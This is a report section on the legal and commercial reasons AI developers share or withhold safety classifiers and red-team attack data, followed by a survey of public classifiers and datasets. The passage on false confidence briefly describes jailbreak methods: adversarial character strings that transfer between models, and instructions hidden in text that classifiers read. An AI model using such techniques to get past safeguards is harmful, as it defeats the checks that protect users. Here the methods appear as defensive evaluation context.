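Publishing safety work can also bring commercial benefits. Strauss and colleagues credit alignment research with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers on their safety practices, including information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ in that category, OpenAI and DeepMind each got a B−, and no other company did better than a D+. A business customer comparing suppliers could use these grades, though there is no good evidence of how many do.

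Publishing safety work can earn a developer praise, even from a competitor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, commended DeepMind in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), for "being honest about the challenge of misalignment" in its long safety paper. Failing to publish safety information can also draw criticism. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

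Openness also helps with recruitment. Carlini had considered starting a non-profit or becoming a professor, but joined Anthropic partly because he believed its staff shared his views on publishing security research. He thought they understood that safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". He admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances. His move doesn't show how many researchers choose an employer this way, but a company competing for a small number of experts may need to attract only a few.

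A company can get most of these benefits by publishing a paper without releasing the working tool. Some of the people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed were more open to sharing data with universities than with competitors, because this would help their employers' reputation and reveal less to rivals. An AI company can similarly improve its reputation by publishing a paper on how a classifier works, while revealing less than if it released the classifier itself.

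Carlini's account suggests that staff may not see this as withholding. As he understood it, Anthropic treats safety as research and publishes it, but not product design, which it treats as something separate. Other employees build the published methods into the product. A production classifier is both a safety measure and part of a product, so a company can sincerely believe that it publishes its safety research while its rivals still have to build their own filters.

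## Liability, privacy and antitrust law

Staff who want to give a rival a classifier or a set of attack records usually need approval from their company's lawyers. The lawyers may worry that someone will use the material against the company in court, that it contains customers' private messages, or that regulators will treat the exchange as collusion. These worries all have some basis in law, but they often go well beyond what any court has decided.

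### Evidence that a company knew

Suppose a chatbot helps a user poison a relative, and the family sues the developer for negligence. The family must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. If the developer's own testers had gotten the same instructions from the chatbot six months earlier, the harm was plainly foreseeable. If managers read the test result and did nothing, the family may also ask for punitive damages.

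The family's lawyers can demand such records through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to relevant and proportionate requests and exempts privileged material such as confidential legal advice, but it does not exempt records just because a company has kept them to itself. Withholding red-team data from competitors therefore does little to keep it out of court.

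Sharing does add some risk. A second company then has a copy of the records, and its staff may write candid emails about them. If the records were part of confidential legal advice, passing them to an outsider can end their legal privilege. The recipient also takes on risk, because a developer that receives 1,000 working jailbreaks and fixes 900 has dated proof that it knew about the other 100.

The Ford Pinto is a better example of liability risk than of hoarding. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the injured passenger's lawyers used Ford's crash tests to show that the company had known about the weak fuel tank. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

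A more recent lawsuit involves a safety classifier. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company never stepped in. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Neither case depended on anything the defendant had shared with a competitor, so they show that internal safety records can be damaging, but not that sharing those records makes them more damaging.

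American law gives some protection to companies that fix problems. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a later repair to prove that the product was defective. Courts have generally not extended this protection to the tests that led to the repair.

### A donated tool that fails

A company that gives a rival a classifier could also face a lawsuit if the classifier misses something. Permissive software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 supply the code "as is" and disclaim liability. But a disclaimer mainly binds the company that accepted the licence, and an injured user of the rival's chatbot would not have accepted it.

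Many American courts look to the *Restatement of Torts*, legal scholars' summary of the law. Under its rule for components, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. A supplier can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and the combination was defective.

Google faced a claim of this kind in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Google and the company behind the chatbot he had used. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the component claim against Google proceed because the mother alleged that Google had helped integrate its technology into the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was responsible.

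On this reasoning, a company that only publishes a classifier is fairly safe, while one that helps a rival install and tune it is less so. But a shared classifier often needs that help, because a threshold that suits one company's traffic may work badly on another's.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Another company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for defects. It is less clear how the exemption applies when a large AI developer gives away a classifier partly to attract customers.

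These rules apply to infrastructure code too. A bug in PyTorch could contribute to an injury, and PyTorch's licence has a similar disclaimer. But companies install a safety classifier specifically to prevent harm, so an injured person's lawyers would examine it early.

Sharing can also change what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. By the same logic, once a good safety classifier is free, a developer that doesn't use one may look careless. This gives developers that already run good classifiers a small legal reason to share them.

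### Error rates quoted in court

The Raine complaint also quotes OpenAI's claim that its moderation technology detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. The parents use this figure to argue that OpenAI could have recognized the danger. Poor results can also help plaintiffs. A lawyer could use Anthropic's test of how often its classifiers stopped an answer too late to tell a jury that the company knew of roughly 117 failures before it released the system.

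A company can't keep a published error rate out of court by calling it hearsay, because American evidence rules let opponents use the company's own statements against it. But the company can also use the figure in its defense, since negligence law doesn't require a perfect filter and a published test is evidence that the company took care. Developers publish error rates regularly, so their lawyers evidently accept the risk. Liability better explains why companies keep monitoring logs and unfixed jailbreaks private than why they keep classifiers private.

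### Customers' messages

The most realistic attack records come from real conversations, which contain personal details. Someone asking how to poison a spouse may give the spouse's name, illness and daily routine. The records may also include similar details from innocent customers whose conversations a classifier flagged by mistake.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, including an attacker. A company sharing such records with a competitor needs a legal ground, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's own. It must also check that the new use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, and share no more than that use requires. Health information and some other sensitive details need further justification. Preventing misuse could well count as a legitimate interest, so the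 regulation doesn't ban the exchange, but it does require companies to justify and document it.

Properly anonymous data fall outside the regulation, but removing names is often not enough. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. Jailbreaks are particularly hard to anonymize because many rely on an invented life story. Software can't easily tell whether "my grandmother Rose, who worked in a chemical plant" is a real person or was invented for the attack, and removing her may stop the attack from working.

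The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, so user agreements matter more there. If a company breaks a promise in its privacy policy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat this as deception. A user who let a company study their flagged conversations to improve its safeguards hasn't obviously agreed to let a competitor read them. Business customers often negotiate stricter terms, since their employees may paste trade secrets into conversations.

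A company can avoid much of this by sharing other material. It can ask paid testers to agree to publication in advance, or have a model write new attacks that resemble real ones. It can also use volunteers. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to the publication of their conversations.

Companies can also exchange hashes, short codes computed from a text. If two companies compute the same hash, they have almost certainly seen the same prompt, and neither has to show it to the other. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists hashed prompts among the information that could help developers catch distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Hashes are good for recognizing a repeated attack, but changing one word of a prompt produces a different hash. Developers also can't train a classifier on hashes, because they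 don't contain the prompt's wording.

Privacy law therefore limits the sharing of real conversations, an especially valuable kind of red-team data. It has little effect on written policies or synthetic examples, which companies also withhold. Lawyers have another reason to limit the number of copies of real conversations, which is that courts can order companies to hand them over. In November 2025 a judge in the news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite its objections about users' privacy.

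### How American antitrust law treats cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The government can sue over a violation, and so can injured customers and competitors, who may recover three times their losses.

In a case under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a court first looks for an agreement between separate companies. A developer that decides on its own to publish a safety classifier hasn't made one, so section 1 can't explain why these classifiers are rarely public. The law matters only when companies exchange tools privately or make decisions together.

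Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less are usually illegal automatically. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court described in three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The party that sues must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by producing something neither could make alone. If they do, the party that sued can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

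A good cause is not enough to justify an agreement between competitors to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and design unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

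Two developers might exchange jailbreaks related to biological weapons without discussing prices, while each still decides when to release its models. Both products get safer, which customers value, so anyone who sued would struggle to show harm at the first step of the rule of reason. If the same developers agreed to hold back their next models for three months, customers would have fewer products to choose from. Just Security warns that such a pause could resemble an agreement to limit output, which may be automatically illegal, and that public safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason.

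The table applies this reasoning to several arrangements. It is a rough guide, since the outcome would depend on the facts.

| Arrangement | Possible harm to competition | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One company publishes a classifier | None through an agreement | Outside section 1 |
| Two companies exchange jailbreaks | The records might reveal an unreleased product | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
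| An open group writes a shared safety test | The test might put small companies at a disadvantage | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Companies agree not to use stricter safeguards than one another | They stop competing on safety | Probably unlawful |
| Companies agree to delay new models | Customers have less choice | Possibly unlawful automatically |

Companies that share safety technology can break antitrust law if they also agree to limit it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls, which included sharing patents, to avoid competing over who would install the equipment first. The carmakers settled the case that year.

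European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows some that benefit consumers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, including joint work on software that controlled the dose of cleaning fluid. The ruling suggests that AI developers may be able to build a safety tool together, as long as each remains free to do better. Companies that operate in Europe would still have to comply with European law even if they had an American exemption.

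### Why lawyers worry anyway

Antitrust law also covers the competitors that develop PyTorch and the Model Context Protocol together. But they do most of their work in public and anyone can use the result, so it is hard to argue that a few large companies are using these projects to shut others out. An exchange of jailbreaks has to be private because publication would help attackers, and it may include only the largest developers. That secrecy can look suspicious to an antitrust lawyer, even though it is there for security.

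Congress has also made joint development easier. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and standards work. Participants that notify the government in advance face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Just Security argues that this does little to help AI security because researchers need to exchange warnings quickly, often without a formal contract.

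Employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record meetings, according to Just Security. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even in talking about how to spot distillation, and had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. The concern is evidently real, but it hasn't stopped all sharing, since the same members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks through the Forum.

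The article argues forcefully that the law needs to change, but it cites no lawsuit against companies for sharing safety information. It was also written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Still, a lack of lawsuits needn't reassure a company's lawyers, who get little credit for approving a harmless exchange but may cost the company a fortune by approving an unlawful one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that perceived risk alone can deter cautious companies.

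### Guidance and review letters

A company that isn't sure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes the plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The department can change its mind later, and the letter doesn't prevent a state or a private party from suing. The FTC issues advisory opinions that serve a similar purpose.

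The procedure has helped competitors share security information before. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information on cybersecurity threats. A letter works best for a standing arrangement like this because, as Just Security points out, an answer often takes months, and a newly discovered jailbreak may no longer matter by then.

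General guidelines would help with smaller exchanges, but the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In response to the agencies' inquiry on possible new guidance, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that they had withdrawn the old guidelines without offering a replacement, and asked them to cover AI safety and security. By August the agencies had not issued anything on the subject.

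Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. Miller points to several existing routes that companies could use without waiting for an exemption. These routes differ in how much protection and oversight they provide.

### The Banks and Schiff proposal

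On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let AI companies cooperate on certain security risks. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records a companion bill introduced in the House the same day, with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange "information or assistance". Assistance includes software and data, so classifiers and red-team records would qualify. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first told the Justice Department the risk and the scope of the restriction.

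The exemption would cover six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, and theft or distillation by China and three other countries. It would clearly cover a shared classifier for nerve-agent recipes, but probably not one for self-harm, fraud or defamation, although those problems may be more common in ordinary chatbot use.

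A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and for an exclusively protective purpose, although the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of the purpose to be something else. A company sharing a classifier that also reduces wrongful refusals could have difficulty proving this, since customers would pay for that improvement. The recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses. The exemption would not cover exchanges of cost information, so engineers would have to be careful when discussing how much a shared safeguard costs to run.

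The sponsors strengthened the exemption as they revised it. Under the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, a company could lose its immunity if the Justice Department or the FTC decided that it was acting in bad faith. The July bill lets the company try to prove its good faith in court. Even if it succeeds, the Justice Department can have the conduct stopped by showing that it would probably increase the risks overall.

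The bill's supporters range from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and a Google executive praised it for giving companies "clear rules of the road". The Office of Senator Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) also quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who argues that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". If the bill passed and companies still didn't exchange tools, antitrust law would look more like a pretext for not sharing them.

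OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Lehane compared this to airlines helping one another with safety. His statement suggests that OpenAI's lawyers are comfortable with at least some kinds of cooperation, though he is not a neutral judge of the law.

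Much of the public argument has been about slowing AI development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A moat here is a barrier that protects established companies from newcomers. The administration has been friendlier to narrower cooperation. In April, it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

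The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also asked antitrust experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts the business group consulted opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The survey is weak evidence on safety tooling because the Chamber doesn't give the number of respondents, and someone who opposes an exemption for a joint delay may not object to sharing a classifier.

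### Is the exemption still in the defence bill?

The senators also tried to attach their proposal to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. They filed it as an amendment on July 13 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which meant that it was not adopted but could still be considered later.

Reports differ on what happened next. In mid-September, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the measure had become part of the defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured an exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, though the headline described only an attempt.

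Congress had not finished the bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version passed by the full House with one from a Senate committee. At the start of December, it was still uncertain whether the final bill would include the exemption. Bloomberg had described the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim.

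### What the cyber threat-sharing law offers

The Banks and Schiff bill borrows its antitrust exemption from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which followed a similar dispute. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers were advising companies not to share information on cyberattacks with competitors, and announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to such sharing. Some companies remained uneasy because the statement couldn't stop private lawsuits, and Congress passed the act 20 months later. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed the limits of antitrust law much, but it made them much clearer.

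The 2015 law goes further than the new bill on liability and privacy.

| Legal risk | Business review letter | 2015 cyber law | Banks and Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department antitrust suit | Statement of current intentions | Exemption | Exemption, if the company proves its purpose |
| Private antitrust suit | No protection | Exemption | Exemption, if the company proves its purpose |
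| Other suits over the act of sharing | No protection | Protection if the company follows the rules | No protection |
| Privacy law | No protection | Permission to share, after removing irrelevant personal details | No protection |

The 2015 law also creates no duty to act on a warning. This helps a recipient that knows about 100 jailbreaks it hasn't fixed, though the warning might still be used as evidence in some other claim. The Banks and Schiff bill would protect a company that exchanged real users' attacks from an antitrust suit, but the company would still have to comply with its privacy policy and European data protection law.

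AI developers can probably use the 2015 law for conventional cyberattacks, such as an attempt to steal model weights from a server. The law fits jailbreaks less well, since a user who gets a chatbot to give a dangerous answer hasn't necessarily broken into anything.

The 2015 law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later in a stopgap funding bill. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that lawmakers then left a longer renewal out of that year's defence bill, with the law due to expire again on January 30, 2026. Congress has relied on short extensions since. These gaps weaken the law, because its main benefit is certainty. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked for the liability protections to run through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization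 bill*). The Banks and Schiff bill has no expiry date.

Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that companies will share much. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of threat indicators exchanged through the government's main automated programme had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The 2015 law was in force throughout. The loss of one large contributor accounted for much of the decline, and companies may still have been sharing information directly with one another, which the programme's figures wouldn't show.

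## Safety classifiers and red-team data released to the public

A developer can publish a safety classifier without a competitor's agreement, so antitrust law is no obstacle, and it takes on little liability. Companies that publish model weights also have a reason to release one. When a hardware shop runs a downloaded Llama model on its own machine, Meta can't see or block the customers' questions. An owner who is nervous about what the chatbot might say may be drawn to a closed model with built-in filters. A free classifier complements the open model by making it an easier choice.

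In the Llama 4 model card, Meta also tells developers that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that they should add tools such as Llama Guard. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' terms, reproduces the passage. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 as part of its Purple Llama project. Willison, in *Announcing Purple Llama*, quotes Meta's aim to "level the playing field" for developers.

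### Who releases classifiers

The table lists well-known public classifiers from large developers. Its details come mainly from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*.

| Classifier | Developer | Release | Parameters | What it checks for | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Google | July 2024 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | A harm described in the prompt | Google's Gemma terms |
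| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12 billion | 14 default categories, which users can rewrite | Meta's Llama licence |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | September 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Nine set categories | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | 21 or 117 billion | Any written policy | Apache 2.0 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | August 2026 | 3 billion | Any yes-or-no question | Apache 2.0 |

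Each company built its classifier from one of its own open-weight models. OpenAI, for instance, released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 and gpt-oss-safeguard less than three months later. This fits the complement argument, which explains why a company would pay to build a public classifier. These companies also would have had little reason to withhold their classifiers because the underlying weights were already public, whereas Anthropic would have to give away a version of Claude to release its own.

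None of these five companies breaks the pattern by selling only closed models while publishing a general-purpose classifier. Google and OpenAI sell closed models, but each based its classifier on its own open models. OpenAI's image classifier for child protection comes closest to an exception because it doesn't accompany an open model, but only approved organizations can use it.

OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, Nolan (2025) suggests that the company wanted to reduce Anthropic's advantage with business customers, who associate Claude with strong safeguards. Nolan cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 32% of the business market for language models and OpenAI 25%. Giving away customizable filters would make Anthropic's advantage cheaper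 to match, much as Meta's Llama releases put pressure on companies that charge for models. The motive is a journalist's inference, but it is compatible with the complement argument.

### What the scores measure

Developers usually report a classifier's F1 score, which combines its recall with its precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

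A classifier's F1 score depends heavily on the share of harmful examples in the test. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 90% if half the examples are harmful. On traffic where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, its F1 score would fall below 2%, because fewer than 1% of the requests it flagged would be harmful.

On seven English test sets of user prompts, the Qwen Team reported an average score of 90.0% for the largest Qwen3Guard, 75.9% for Llama Guard 4 and 70.4% for the middle-sized ShieldGemma. Qwen3Guard labels some content "controversial", and its user decides whether to treat this as safe or unsafe. The team counted whichever setting scored higher on each test, which raised Qwen3Guard's average. With either setting fixed for all seven tests, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of an earlier open classifier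 called PolyGuard.

The better setting differs between tests because their makers drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Any classifier with a fixed definition of harm will have the same problem when another company adopts it.

### A classifier that reads the policy

An ordinary classifier learns the policy it enforces from thousands of labelled examples, so a company that changes the policy must relabel examples and retrain the classifier. Gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy as part of its input.

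A gaming forum might let members complain about cheating but not explain how to install cheat software. The forum gives the model this rule and a member's post. The model writes out its reasoning and returns a label, and the forum decides how to act on it. If the moderators later allow cheats in single-player games, they only have to edit a sentence.

Because the policy is separate from the model, almost anyone can use the model to apply their own written rules. OpenAI could publish it without releasing its own policies, and a rival can run it without showing OpenAI what it forbids. For *CourtGuard* (2026), outside researchers gave the smaller model safety policies from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Users can also rewrite the categories in Meta's Llama Guard, but Meta trained that model around a standard list.

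OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two public models with others. In the first test, each model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them.

| Model | Right on every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
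| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column understate the models' accuracy because an answer counts only if it is right on every policy. If the test had ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get only about 48% of the answers entirely right. The extra training clearly helped, since the larger model scored almost 14 points higher than the model it came from.

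OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than its model on complex risks, so a company with plenty of red-team data may prefer to build its own. It also acknowledges that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to check everything on a large platform. Developers can read this reasoning to see how the model reached a label, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy.

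Mistral's classifier avoids most of the computation that reasoning requires. It answers a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" with a single token, and the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" give a score. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli et al., 2026) reports an F1 score of 91.3% on categories of harm that differed from those in its training, compared with 94.1% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. Mistral's classifier runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics chip. For many platforms, the savings would justify the slightly lower score, though Mistral ran the comparison itself.

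### Do open classifiers give false confidence?

Some security experts in the *Fortune* article worried that customers would trust gpt-oss-safeguard too much, since attackers can practise on their own copies. A string of nonsense characters can sometimes make a model ignore its instructions, and a string found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. David Krueger, a professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, said the release would also make similar safeguards easier to bypass.

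Other experts thought the risk was worth taking. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some problems in the short term but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of Oxford University said his group had accidentally found a method that beat the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He argued that even if determined attackers will succeed, open tools are still useful against less determined ones.

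OpenAI responded by pointing Nolan to its announcement and technical report. In the announcement, OpenAI recommends several layers of protection, a reasonable answer to customers who might rely on one classifier. The attack results in the report are less reassuring. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model OpenAI had built it from. For the larger pair, the figures were 73% and 78%.

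OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so it doesn't show how often the models would fail as classifiers. OpenAI also considered resistance to jailbreaks less important for these models because users aren't supposed to talk to them directly. But users write the text that the classifiers read, and can include instructions to the classifiers in it.

Later tests found that the model can misapply a complicated policy even when nobody is attacking it, which is a more ordinary reason for caution. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a policy and asked them to list exactly which rules had been broken. In the easiest version, each rule stood alone. The next version added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restated the policy in invented terms so that models couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

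| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

Checking one rule at a time solves much of the problem with exceptions, but the policies at that level had about 29 rules on average, so a company would have to run an already slow model about 29 times per conversation. Under the strict scoring, a model that found five of six broken rules got no credit, although a platform would probably have blocked the conversation anyway. Still, real policies are full of exceptions, such as allowing advanced virology for approved universities, and a customer who pastes in a long policy shouldn't assume the model follows all of it.

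*LPG* (2026) tested whether models used the policy by taking unsafe conversations and deleting only the rules each one had broken, which made "safe" the correct label. A small general-purpose model changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a model trained specifically as a guard, did so in only 36%, apparently because it often relied on what it had learned in training. The experiment didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, but any customer could run a similar test before trusting a portable classifier.

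A company that adopts a classifier with fixed categories also adopts someone else's view of harm. In the *Fortune* article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warned that adopting OpenAI's standards across the industry could entrench one perspective on safety. That objection applies less to a model that reads the user's own policy than to Qwen3Guard, whose categories include "politically sensitive topics". The Qwen Team defines these as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. A European newspaper and a Chinese website might disagree about what belongs in that category.

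### Public red-team data

Anthropic was an early contributor of public attack data, publishing 38,961 attacks in 2022 that paid workers had made on its experimental models. Claude was not yet on sale, so the records didn't expose a commercial product. Researchers at Meta, a competitor, later took prompts from Anthropic's 2022 safety data and generated new answers with their own models. They used about 14,000 labelled examples to train the first Llama Guard, which Meta released to the public.

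The table shows some of the main collections. For the five from ToxicChat to Qwen3GuardTest, the size is the number of examples Calvi and colleagues used for testing, which can be smaller than the full collection. Several of the collections in the table contain labelled harmful text, with or without deliberate attacks.

| Collection | Publisher | Year | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team attacks | Anthropic | 2022 | 38,961 | Conversations between paid attackers and early models |
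| Moderation set | OpenAI | 2022 | 1,680 | Text labelled by type of harm |
| ToxicChat | University researchers | 2023 | 2,853 | Real users' questions to an open chatbot |
| HarmBench | University and non-profit researchers | 2024 | 841 | Harmful requests and models' answers |
| Aegis 2.0 | Nvidia | 2025 | 1,928 | Labelled prompts and answers |
| RTP-LX | Microsoft | 2025 | 42,239 | Toxic text in 28 languages |
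| Qwen3GuardTest | Alibaba | 2025 | 1,059 | Answers and reasoning from models, labelled by people |
| SafePyramid | ByteDance | 2026 | 1,000 conversations, 3,000 policies | Model-written conversations with lists of broken rules |

Developers use public safety datasets to train classifiers and to compare them. Mistral trained its Shieldstral classifier on 54.1 million examples, including 45.2 million text examples made from open-source datasets. The amount of original text was smaller, because the researchers paired the same text with several questions and duplicated some examples with new wording. They also used a language model to remove examples with doubtful labels, since many public datasets contain mistakes. Shieldstral matched the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on the text tests, with both averaging 84.9%. Public data can evidently save a smaller company much of the work of collecting and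 labelling examples, as long as it has the staff to clean the data.

Public collections lose value as tests over time. SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts from 2023, now barely separates the better classifiers. Most classifiers in Alibaba's comparison scored 98% or more, although the two ShieldGemma models scored about 84%. Newer attacks may also look nothing like those in an old collection.

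The company collections in the table are poor substitutes for the attack records companies keep private. Anthropic's data predates its commercial chatbot, and ByteDance's conversations are synthetic. OpenAI published its moderation set years before its open-weight gpt-oss models, so closed-model companies do sometimes release safety data. But the 1,680 labelled texts in that set reveal far less than a log of successful attacks on ChatGPT would.

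### ROOST and the upkeep of open tools

A released classifier still needs documentation, testing and a place for users to report problems. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, does some of this work. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with backing from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and several philanthropic donors. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes it as a $27 million organization, a small sum compared with what its corporate backers spend on AI.

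ROOST maintains Osprey and Coop. Osprey applies a platform's rules to events such as new posts and log-ins, and Coop is a tool for reviewing flagged material. Osprey began at Discord, and the social network Bluesky also uses it. Both programs resemble infrastructure code in that each platform supplies its own rules, so companies can share the programs without revealing what they block.

ROOST spent months helping OpenAI prepare gpt-oss-safeguard by asking developers what they needed, testing the model and writing documentation. Discord and two smaller companies, SafetyKit and Tomoro, also tested the model early. On release day, ROOST opened a model community where users can exchange test results and advice. OpenAI later published its teen-safety policies there, covering six subjects including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. One of the organizations OpenAI had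 consulted, everyone.ai, then wrote its own policy on teenagers becoming too dependent on chatbots, a small example of the outside contributions that make publishing infrastructure worthwhile.

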